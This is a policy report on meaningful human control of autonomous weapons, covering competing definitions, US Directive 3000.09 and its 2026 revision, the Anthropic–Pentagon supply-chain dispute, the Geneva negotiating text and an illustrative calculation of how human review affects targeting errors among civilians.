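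Suppose the commander would never have wanted a strike on a fighter holding a child by the hand. A drone that fires anyway fails the tracking condition, even if it has kept to its area, hours and target description. A drone that reliably holds fire in such cases could pass with nobody watching. Adding an operator makes no difference if the picture is too poor to show the child, because the drone and the operator together still do not respond to the child's presence. Tracking therefore tests the whole arrangement, and the number of approvals is only indirect evidence of whether it passes. The condition is hard to apply because somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant and then find out, before a war, how a system will respond to situations its designers may not have imagined.

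These definitions overlap considerably. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) merges the published proposals into a framework built around awareness, the choice and preparation of the weapon, control of the context in which it operates, predictability and accountability. Most writers would accept that list, but they still disagree over whether a person must also act at the time of each attack.

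### Sharkey's levels and a strict default

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, ranked five ways a person and a program can share the work of an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini slightly change the fourth and fifth, and their version closely fits the three arrangements.

| Level | Who does what | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person finds and selects the target and starts the attack | Confirmation, with a person doing the selecting too |
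| 2 | A program offers alternative targets and a person chooses among them | Confirmation, with a choice |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it | Confirmation in its barest form |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can call it off | Veto |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks within goals that people set beforehand | Prior authorisation |

The levels rank how much authority a person has, not how carefully that person checks a target. An officer at level 2 who has ten minutes to choose among forty nominations can spend 15 seconds on each, while an officer at level 3 with a single nomination can spend all ten minutes checking it. The two levels can also be hard to tell apart, because a program that shows one strong candidate beside two implausible ones formally offers a choice, even though the officer is in practice approving a single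 target.

Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think that a single level of human control suits every weapon. They call the Dutch government's approach too permissive because it places control at the planning stage and leaves the weapon unrestrained afterwards. They consider a uniform demand for close control too strict, since it could outlaw shell and missile defences that nobody has seriously challenged. They start instead from three functions that human control should serve. It should catch malfunctions before they harm civilians, secure the conditions for holding somebody responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

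Their rule is level 1 or 2 by default. A lower level becomes acceptable only if states have agreed internationally on an exception, written for a specific type of weapon and its use. Each exception takes an "if–then" form. The "if" part states what the mission is, where the weapon will operate and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level. They suggest several:

- For planned strikes on targets that people have already chosen, level 3 is enough, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.
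- For weapons that attack people, or vehicles and buildings with people in them, in places without civilians such as deserts or the high seas, level 3 is the minimum, so that somebody can check for wounded or surrendering soldiers.
- For systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as Phalanx, level 4 may do.

Level 5 is never acceptable. Loitering over an area, learned decision-making and operating in swarms are all reasons for more control, because they make a weapon harder to predict.

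This rule is stricter than one requiring human confirmation, because even approving what the software has selected is an exception, and an armed force would need other states' agreement before relying on it. The states that want to use a weapon have to win agreement, whereas in negotiations over a ban the states that want to prohibit it do. The drawback is that, under a treaty drafted this way, even a warship's gun would be unlawful until governments had agreed on its exception. Judging by the Geneva talks, that could take years.

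Two other parts of the proposal are open to question. Level 4 suits Phalanx in principle, but a Phalanx crew has little real chance to use the veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly concede this when they suggest that defences needing a split-second response may need separate rules, with displays that show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile. They also require a weapon to explain its choices in terms its operator can understand, and in 2019 they accepted that most deep neural networks could not do this. A drone that used such a network to recognise fighters would have failed their test even if a person had chosen every target.

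### The drone over the market

The market-town drone, sent out at dawn to hunt until noon, shows where the definitions differ.

| Definition | The least it requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Approval of each attack | A person must initiate each attack and know why the software suggested this man |
| Roff and Moyes | Approval of each attack | Strikes on men in different streets at different hours are separate attacks, and each needs a human order |
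| Horowitz and Scharre | Limits set in advance | One informed decision to use the weapon can suffice, but a commander at dawn would hardly know enough about the market |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No fixed arrangement | The drone must respond to the reasons that matter, so a person has to look if the software cannot |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | More than approval | A person must find the target or choose it from several, because no exception covers a loitering weapon among civilians |

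None of the definitions treats a veto as sufficient where civilians may be present. In practice, Horowitz and Scharre's definition comes close to the stricter ones because of the information it requires.

The definitions differ more for the short mission against tanks on empty steppe. Horowitz and Scharre could accept a single decision at launch. Article 36 might too, if the tanks were close enough together for striking them to count as one attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini would want somebody to approve the strike on each tank, in case its crew was climbing out to surrender.

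### Command instead of control

Some critics think "control" is the wrong word. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that control conflicts with the purpose of autonomy, since it makes little sense to field a machine that can act alone and then require a person to supervise everything it does. Supervision also depends on radio links that an enemy can disrupt. They add that armed forces assign responsibility through command rather than control.

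A 2026 proposal for "meaningful human command" is modelled on mission command, which dates back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of a mission, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The commander would brief a machine in much the same way and would remain accountable for the result. Devitt had already used the term in *Meaningful human command* (2023), linking it to "advance control directives", which are modelled on the documents in which patients record their wishes about future treatment. Before deployment, people would set down which actions a system may take in which circumstances. Both proposals are forms of prior authorisation as this report uses the term, although the 2026 version leaves the machine more discretion.

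Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their definition with a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks a route and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, but it takes the detour because delay could kill the soldier. The commander approves the change partway along.

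Most people would want a human driver to do the same. But the example works because the machine is trying to save the person most at risk, and a mistaken detour does little harm. The equivalent over the market would be a drone ordered to report back if more than two bystanders might die. It detects three, loses its link and fires because the target is important. The drone breaks the commander's limit when nobody can enforce it, whereas a rule requiring confirmation before firing would have prevented the shot.

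The proposal's defenders could answer that a commander may make some limits absolute. That would be sensible, but the proposal would then become prior authorisation within fixed limits, and the question would again be whether limits set at dawn can protect people hours later. Hepworth and colleagues also criticise what they call a micro-management approach, which is a narrower idea of control than some advocates of meaningful human control hold. Horowitz and Scharre's definition, for example, would already accept much of what Hepworth and colleagues want.

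### Whether a vague standard is useful

A more common complaint is that "meaningful human control" has no clear meaning. Ekelhof wrote in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that nobody knows what it means in practice. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, calls the standard useless and potentially harmful without refinement, but recommends adopting it with a three-factor test. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that the phrase could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that seems to settle questions without answering them.

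A vague definition can do harm because armed forces keep buying and using weapons while diplomats debate the wording. Bode concludes that this practice already shapes what counts as enough control. The systems she studied usually involve a person, often one who authorises specific attacks, but the speed and complexity of the work reduce what that person can contribute. If no one specifies the standard, an arrangement like this may come to count as enough control by default.

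Roff and Moyes reply that critics focus on the word "meaningful" and misunderstand its purpose, which is to mark that governments still have to work out what form of control is necessary. Article 36 (2016) likewise says that it has always presented the phrase as a way to structure the debate. Roff and Moyes accept that it is hard to specify exactly how much control is sufficient and that drawing the line is a political choice. They maintain that people can still assess categories of technology against the elements. Their two starting premises describe cases that fail under any interpretation, in which a machine applies force with no human control or a person presses the fire button when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening.

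Meaningful human control can be a useful standard without an exact definition, at least up to a point. The law of war already relies on terms without exact limits, such as "excessive" harm. Destroying a crowded market to kill one sentry is excessive, although nobody can say where the threshold lies. A government that accepted meaningful human control as a standard could no longer claim, as the British defence ministry's doctrine note implied, that a drone that fires on its own sensors' evidence is only a small step from one that needs human approval first.

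Few armed forces would admit to either of these clear cases. The definitions are harder to apply when an officer has seen 20 seconds of video, knows roughly how the software works and approves a strike on a man in the market. He has taken a positive action, he has some information, and he will be accountable. Article 36 would ask whether his information was adequate, and Horowitz and Scharre whether it was sufficient, but neither definition specifies how much time or evidence he should have had.

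## What national rules and the Geneva text require

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued a directive. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive sets many requirements for designers, testers and senior officials before a weapon is fielded, but it does not require anyone to approve each engagement afterwards.

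### Directive 3000.09

The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The US government explained in an August 2018 paper that no fixed level of judgement suits every case, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

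Judgement over the use of force also requires less than control of the weapon. It means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and decide that the use will be careful and lawful. A commander can make all of these decisions before launch. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) offers a stricter reading, in which operators must remain able to intervene in the system and override it when necessary. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that need no further operator intervention once activated.

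The directive separates such weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous, because it steers itself to a target that a person picked. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can watch and halt an engagement, fall in between. Autonomous weapons correspond roughly to prior authorisation, semi-autonomous ones to confirmation, and operator-supervised ones to veto.

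Most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review in addition to the ordinary legal and technical checks. Before formal development starts, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must all approve the weapon. Before it goes into service, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment must all approve it.

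The weapon must also work in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it, and must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off or ask an operator for more input. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring confirmation, and it doesn't apply to engagements within the limits. If the software changes, for example through machine learning, the weapon must go through testing again.

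Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised weapons that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects and not at people. The second exemption covers guns like Phalanx. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for "urgent military need", and a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when that happens. The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions or software that isn't part of a weapon.

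Under these rules, the drone sent out at dawn to hunt fighters in a market until noon would need approval from senior officials twice, and they might well refuse. If they agreed, nobody would have to approve its individual strikes, because the review covers a type of weapon and takes place in Washington, perhaps years before the drone is sent out. Operators of semi-autonomous weapons must select the target, but only because the directive defines the class that way. Nothing obliges a force to use a semi-autonomous weapon over a town when it also has an autonomous one.

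The exemption may still encourage human confirmation without requiring it, because a developer who leaves the choice of target to an operator avoids two rounds of senior approval. This incentive would weaken if reviews became quick or waivers common.

### The order to revise it

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The think tank CSIS notes in *Defining Autonomy* that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update must respect the chain of command and match the memorandum's wider policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Lawyers at Crowell & Moring (2026) thought it could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

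The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No revised directive had become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon may have revised it quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April, although a 2023 law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, warning against a rushed update. Much of his argument concerns American interests. A badly tested weapon might kill American or allied soldiers, or civilians in a country that hosts American bases, and the host might then close the bases or its airspace. An enemy could try to exploit this by tricking such a weapon into causing an incident. Gallego asked Hegseth to explain by 26 June how the new directive would guard against this.

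In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to allow human supervision, give operators a way to intervene or end an engagement, send them adequate data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. These rules go further than the directive and would at least give operators the means to veto a strike, but would not require them to approve strikes. The draft is stricter on nuclear weapons and would forbid the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch them.

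A separate bill, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, comes closer to a confirmation rule. Gizmodo reported when Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill that it would give a human commander the final say on any course of action an autonomous weapon takes. But "final say" could mean a veto as well as an approval.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning because of concern about AI that generates target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive does not currently cover software that produces a target list if an officer approves the strikes. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the extension would be a "big change".

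None of this was law by late November. The House passed its defence bill in July, but Democrats blocked the Senate's version the same month to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiators were still working on a final text in November, Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported.

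### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The chapter on future targeting in the doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in full.

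The quoted wording could describe a move from confirmation to veto, if a person monitors and can stop the attack in time, or to prior authorisation, if the person can only watch.

Doctrine guides how forces fight but doesn't by itself authorise a new weapon, so an autonomous weapon built to fit this chapter would still need the senior review. The document also contains many cautions, including one against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" to address the moral and legal dilemmas of relying on AI, but doesn't supply any.

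The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions sounds firmer, but it is weaker than a rule that no weapon fires until a person has approved the target. The official who gave the assurance didn't define which operational decisions are critical. Choosing to send a drone to a district is plainly one, and an official could say that a human was in the loop for it even if the drone then picked its own targets there. The official also said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements describe present practice, whereas the chapter is about the future, so they don't contradict it.

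### A supplier's terms as a limit

For a few months in 2026, the strictest limit on American autonomous weapons under serious discussion came from the American company Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and supplied the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

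After negotiations failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two different laws. The label bars the company's products from Pentagon contract work. Anthropic sued and put its losses in the billions of dollars, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the two designations and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The law before Judge Lin requires a bad motive on the supplier's part, and she found none. The appeals court read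 the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as requiring only a risk, whatever the supplier intends.

The majority found it sufficient that Claude had refused some tasks from government users and that Anthropic had suggested a possible military operation would breach its terms. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

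Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

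The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate, while Anthropic's contract term was a flat refusal that an outside party could enforce, partly by training the model to decline. The judges in the majority objected to the term for that reason. A system that holds fire when somebody's condition isn't met will sometimes hold fire when its users need it to shoot, and requiring human confirmation carries the same risk. In this case, a company that answers to no electorate had set the condition, and commanders could not be sure in advance when it would apply.

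The limit was also narrow and easy to get around. It bound only one supplier, and according to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon made an agreement with a competitor, OpenAI, that refers to existing policy requirements for human control. The limit also did not stop the armed forces from using Claude to help people choose targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and Bloomberg reported its use in operations against Iran. An officer who approved an AI-proposed strike after a few seconds' thought would presumably have been within Anthropic's terms, since the attack would not have been fully autonomous.

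The June memorandum makes such terms harder to keep. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring read this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

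### The Geneva wording, from December to September

Diplomats in Geneva have been trying to agree on a sentence about the human role in using autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any party that dislikes the sentence can block it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, records what the group had provisionally accepted before its last year of work. (GGE stands for Group of Governmental Experts, and LAWS for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

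The Geneva text applies to systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Requiring a person to approve every engagement would therefore amount to a ban on using these systems autonomously. The text bans some of them, including any whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For the rest, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that their use and effects comply with international law.

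States "should" secure this control through several measures. People have to assess the legal obligations and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake on its own. The weapon must stay within a defined perimeter and must not significantly change its mission without human intervention. Someone must be able to switch it off in time, or it must be able to disable itself.

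Limiting the number of engagements is the measure closest to requiring human confirmation. If a drone needs a new order for each strike, a person has to reconsider every time, even though the drone still picks the target. If one order allows 40 strikes, few of them get that review. The text doesn't specify a number.

The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) lists a further rolling text from June 2026, draft reports dated 7 July and 3 September, and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The wording on the human role changed during drafting.

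| Version | Words on the human role | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 rolling text | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" | Starting point for 2026 |
| July 2026 draft report | "human judgment and control" are "needed" | A statement that this does not necessarily mean constant direct human control |
| Chair's suggestion, debated from 31 August | "control and human judgment" are "needed" | People may exercise control "directly or indirectly"; the limit on the number of engagements goes |
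| Final report, 5 September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Further cuts, including the reference to ethics |

In "human judgement and control", the word "human" covers both nouns. Changing the order to "control and human judgement" makes it clearly cover only the second, so a reader could take control to include something a machine does. According to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Pakistan's delegate made this objection and asked who besides people would set a weapon's area or keep the ability to switch it off. The chair's next sentence partly answered him by saying that human beings exercise the control, and Greece accepted the new order for that reason.

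The chair's version allowed people to control the weapon directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of the attack that its use will comply with the law. Norway objected that this would seem to make a judgement before activation enough in every case. Pakistan feared that the judgement could replace control, because a state could satisfy the paragraph by predicting in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards.

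Ireland proposed that people should also keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Norway supported a version of this that referred to reassessment when circumstances change. If an unexpected crowd arrived at the market at about ten o'clock, a commander who had judged the mission lawful at dawn would already have met the chair's wording. Under the Irish or Norwegian wording, he would also need some means of calling the drone back or narrowing its task, but none of the three wordings requires anyone to approve a strike.

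Finland objected that every weapon passes a point after which nobody can stop it, and Singapore thought the Irish wording impossible to apply to air defence. Norway replied that it did not mean constant control, but that people must be able to act on a fresh judgement whenever the law requires one. This is a sensible reading, and it would not restrict the warship's gun, but it depends on the law to settle when that is.

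The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the report's description of autonomous weapons and its affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. It also pointed out that the report no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The report mentions only international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, whereas earlier drafts covered international law in general.

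Some of these cuts affect human approval more than others. Whether an operator can see what a drone has found, and stop it, depends largely on decisions engineers make years before the attack, so a text that covers only use addresses the problem late. The text also no longer requires explainability, which an operator needs in order to question a target the system nominates. The narrowing of the law probably has less effect on the battlefield, where the rules on targeting apply anyway.

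### Why governments wanted different words

The disagreements are more about what a new phrase might later oblige governments to do than about whether people should be involved. Nobody in the September debate argued for weapons without any human role.

According to the Lieber Institute's summary, the United States maintains that the law of war already requires human judgement where it matters, that a fixed standard could hamper its forces against adversaries who ignore it, and that commanders and operators remain accountable in any case. In March 2026 its delegation rejected "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care". By September, according to Pakistan's delegate, the Americans were willing to have people give effect to their judgement through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before using the weapon. He welcomed that but said the two sides were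 still divided over care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander may have been very careful in launching a weapon that nobody could then restrain.

Israel supported "control and human judgement" because it thought the older phrase encouraged readers to infer a duty of continuous control. It also wanted to delete the chair's condition that people determine whether the use is lawful, arguing that the law of war does not require a human determination in each use. It thought the text should state the legal outcome and leave the process to states, and it asked for the list of measures to apply "where appropriate". Canada also did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. The Red Cross, which thinks existing law requires control over a weapon's effects, called the measures a minimum.

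Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, joined the consensus but took a narrow view of what the text requires. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said on the last day that every "must" in the text reflects obligations a state already has, and that references to "control and human judgment" create no new standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase. Turkey also opposes treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty, and wants it to leave military research and industry alone.

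Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch. In papers to the group in earlier years, Russia argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep control. It also argued that terms such as "meaningful human control" have no basis in law and politicise the talks.

The British delegation liked the new word order for a more theoretical reason. Armed forces control their weapons not only through a person at a screen but also through means such as governance, testing and limits built into the system. On this view, the legal judgement must remain human, and the control measures then put it into effect. This account is coherent and fits the way a warship's crew uses its gun. But measures settled long before an attack may put into effect a judgement that has since become wrong, which is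 why Norway wanted a reference to reassessment.

China took the opposite side on the wording. Its delegate called human control the core of the provision and supported going back to "human judgment and control", but he objected to several of the measures that would spell out what the phrase requires. China found the limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive and would have kept only the one on types of target. It was concerned that a bar on changing a weapon's parameters after activation would rule out reliable human authorisation, and it wanted capabilities for deactivation and self-destruction only "as needed".

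Ireland and Austria wanted a stricter text. Ireland accepts that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but it opposed the reversed phrase and, with Portugal and Egypt, asked for the limit on the number of engagements to return. Norway also supported that limit and called a fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes a "very practical way" to keep a weapon's behaviour in line with what its commander intended. Austria wanted the paragraph on context to state what human judgement "requires" instead of what it "entails", the chair's word, and, like Ireland, wanted a clearer reference to protecting civilians. Austria's reasons go beyond existing law. At a conference it held in Vienna in April 2024, its then foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, argued that humans should continue to decide who lives and who dies.

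### The votes in New York and the Review Conference

Austria has also taken the subject to the United Nations General Assembly, where resolutions pass by majority vote and no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument, according to Anews. The resolutions are not binding, and states that vote for negotiations may still want very different rules.

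Support has also grown inside the convention. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument based on the experts' text. Of these, 70 are voting members of the convention, a majority of its parties, but under the consensus rule a majority can't start negotiations by itself.

The parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The conference instead gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not given a clear and immediate mandate to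 negotiate one.

The group's task is now to produce an instrument, which is a gain for supporters of a treaty because its previous mandate was only to formulate elements of one "without prejudging its nature". But Turkey, which opposes a treaty, can point out that the instrument's legal nature is still undecided. The experts must return to the disputes over "control", the number of engagements and whether the measures are compulsory, and a single party can still block a binding text at the end of the two years.

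## The case for confirmation: fewer mistakes among civilians

Neither the American directive nor the Geneva text requires a person to approve each strike. Supporters of such a rule argue on practical grounds that recognition software used among civilians selects many of the wrong people as targets, and that a person who looks before the weapon fires can reject some of them. A short calculation shows how large this benefit is and when most of it disappears.

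### Why the same software does worse in a town

In the market-town example, software that rarely misjudged any one person still flagged about five civilians for every fighter. The result follows from a general formula. Let p be the share of the people in view who are fighters, s the share of fighters that the software flags, and f the share of civilians that it flags by mistake. Of everyone in view, a share ps are fighters whom the software has flagged, and a share (1 − p)f are civilians whom it has flagged. The share of nominations that are correct is therefore:

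ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that s is 0.90 and f is 0.05. All figures in this example are illustrative and describe no real weapon. On a stretch of front line where 80 per cent of the people in view are fighters, the formula gives 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.01), so about 99 per cent of nominations are correct. In a town where 2 per cent are fighters, it gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27 per cent. If the same software assesses 10,000 people in each place, it flags 7,200 fighters and 100 civilians at the front, and 180 fighters and 490 civilians in the town.

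If a manufacturer tests a drone near the front and finds that 99 per cent of its nominations are correct, that result depends as much on the share of fighters in the area as on the drone. A buyer who means to use it in a town needs to know separately what share of fighters it nominates (s) and what share of civilians it nominates by mistake (f). The buyer also needs an estimate of the share of people in the town who are fighters (p), which nobody is likely to know well. For example, a commander who thinks that one person in ten is a fighter might expect two nominations in three to be correct, but if the true figure is one in fifty, only about one in four will be.

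### What a person's check adds

Now suppose a person reviews every nomination in the town before the drone may fire. A careful reviewer approves 95 per cent of the correct nominations and 20 per cent of the false ones. A hurried reviewer approves 99 per cent of the correct ones and 80 per cent of the false ones.

| Check, per 10,000 people in the town | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Share of approvals that are correct |
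|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Careful | 171 | 98 | 64% |
| Hurried | 178 | 392 | 31% |

The careful reviewer spares 392 civilians and lets nine fighters go, while the hurried one spares 98 civilians and approves almost every other strike, so his approval is close to a formality. Both would satisfy a rule that requires only a person's approval for each strike.

At the front, the careful reviewer would let 360 fighters go to spare 80 civilians. Some people would still accept that trade, but it is far worse than the one in the town. This is why the argument from mistakes supports confirmation where civilians may be present but gives much less support to a rule for every battlefield.

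Even with the careful check, more than a third of approvals are wrong. For 95 per cent of approvals to be correct, the reviewer would have to reject more than 98 per cent of the false nominations, which would be hard for someone watching drone video. Perhaps a force should not use software like this to hunt for fighters in the town, even with a reviewer.

The calculation also overstates the reviewer's accuracy. The software shows him the civilians who look most like fighters on camera, such as a man carrying a length of pipe on his shoulder. A reviewer who would misjudge one in five randomly chosen civilians might misjudge two in five of these. He would then approve strikes on 196 civilians, and the share of correct approvals would fall to 47 per cent.

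A human reviewer will miss some of the machine's errors because he makes the same ones. If a pipe looks like a rocket launcher to the software in the drone's video, it will probably look like one to the reviewer, who is watching the same video. Reviewers also tend to defer to the machine, which adds to the errors they share. A reviewer is most useful when he has something the software lacked, such as a second camera angle, footage from an hour earlier, or a soldier on the radio who knows that a plumber lives on that street.

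### Recognition in clutter and unfamiliar places

So far f has been 0.05 in both places, but in practice it is likely to be higher in a town, where there are more things to mistake for a target and more things in the way. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a system for tracking people from the air with very little computing power. Its developers collected drone footage with nobody in it, because swaying vegetation, shimmering water and moving shadows can set off false alarms. They trained the system on 640 of these clips, kept 150 from other videos for testing, and report that this material had a disproportionate effect on the final false-alarm rate. They had filmed the place where they meant to use the system, whereas an army that sends a drone to a town it has never filmed has no such clips.

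Tests on military images have produced uneven results. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) had an image-recognition model sort 289 images of vehicles by function, for instance into trucks, armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled guns. The images came from three public videos shot in Ukraine. The model was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third. The researchers, who work at the Dutch institute TNO, attribute the difference to video quality. They had not trained the model for this task, and building a good classifier wasn't their aim, so a military supplier could presumably do better. But testing the model only on the two clearer videos would not have revealed its much lower accuracy on the third.

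*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that TNO researchers carried out with arms companies and other institutes. They ran eight families of widely available detectors on 3,316 video frames that their consortium had recorded in France and Norway, including scenes with snow, rain and vehicles partly hidden by trees. The consortium has never published the footage, so no detector can have been trained on it. Detectors were scored on average precision, which rises when they find more of the real objects and when fewer of their finds are false. A find counts only if the box drawn by the detector overlaps the object's true position well enough. The best detector scored 29.3 per cent. For small objects seen from the air (under 32 by 32 pixels), none exceeded 10 per cent on a stricter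 version of the score.

The detectors would perform better in use than those numbers suggest. A detector could score lower for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box it drew, which the researchers doubt would matter to a soldier. All the detectors had been trained on civilian images, and the researchers conclude that training on military ones is still crucial. After further training on drone footage of Chinese cities, one detector's score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent on images taken from the air but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent on images taken from the ground.

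Neither test measured f, the rate at which software mistakes civilians for fighters. Liezenga and colleagues put tanks, cars and buses in a single "vehicle" class, so a detector with a perfect score might still be unable to tell an army lorry from a bus. They note that a human operator would have to judge how threatening each detected person or vehicle was. The tests do show that recognition can degrade sharply when the picture or the viewpoint changes, as happens when a force moves a weapon from the front to a town.

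Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe AI models as brittle because their performance often drops quickly outside the conditions of the training data, sometimes because of differences that a person would think irrelevant. They give the hypothetical case of a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe that then performs badly in the tropics. Such failures can be hard to detect because nobody can fully inspect how the model reaches its results.

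A little evidence also comes from combat. Russia tried letting its Lancet drones guide themselves over the last stretch of an attack, and according to Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026), this made them less accurate against moving, camouflaged targets. The report gives no figures.

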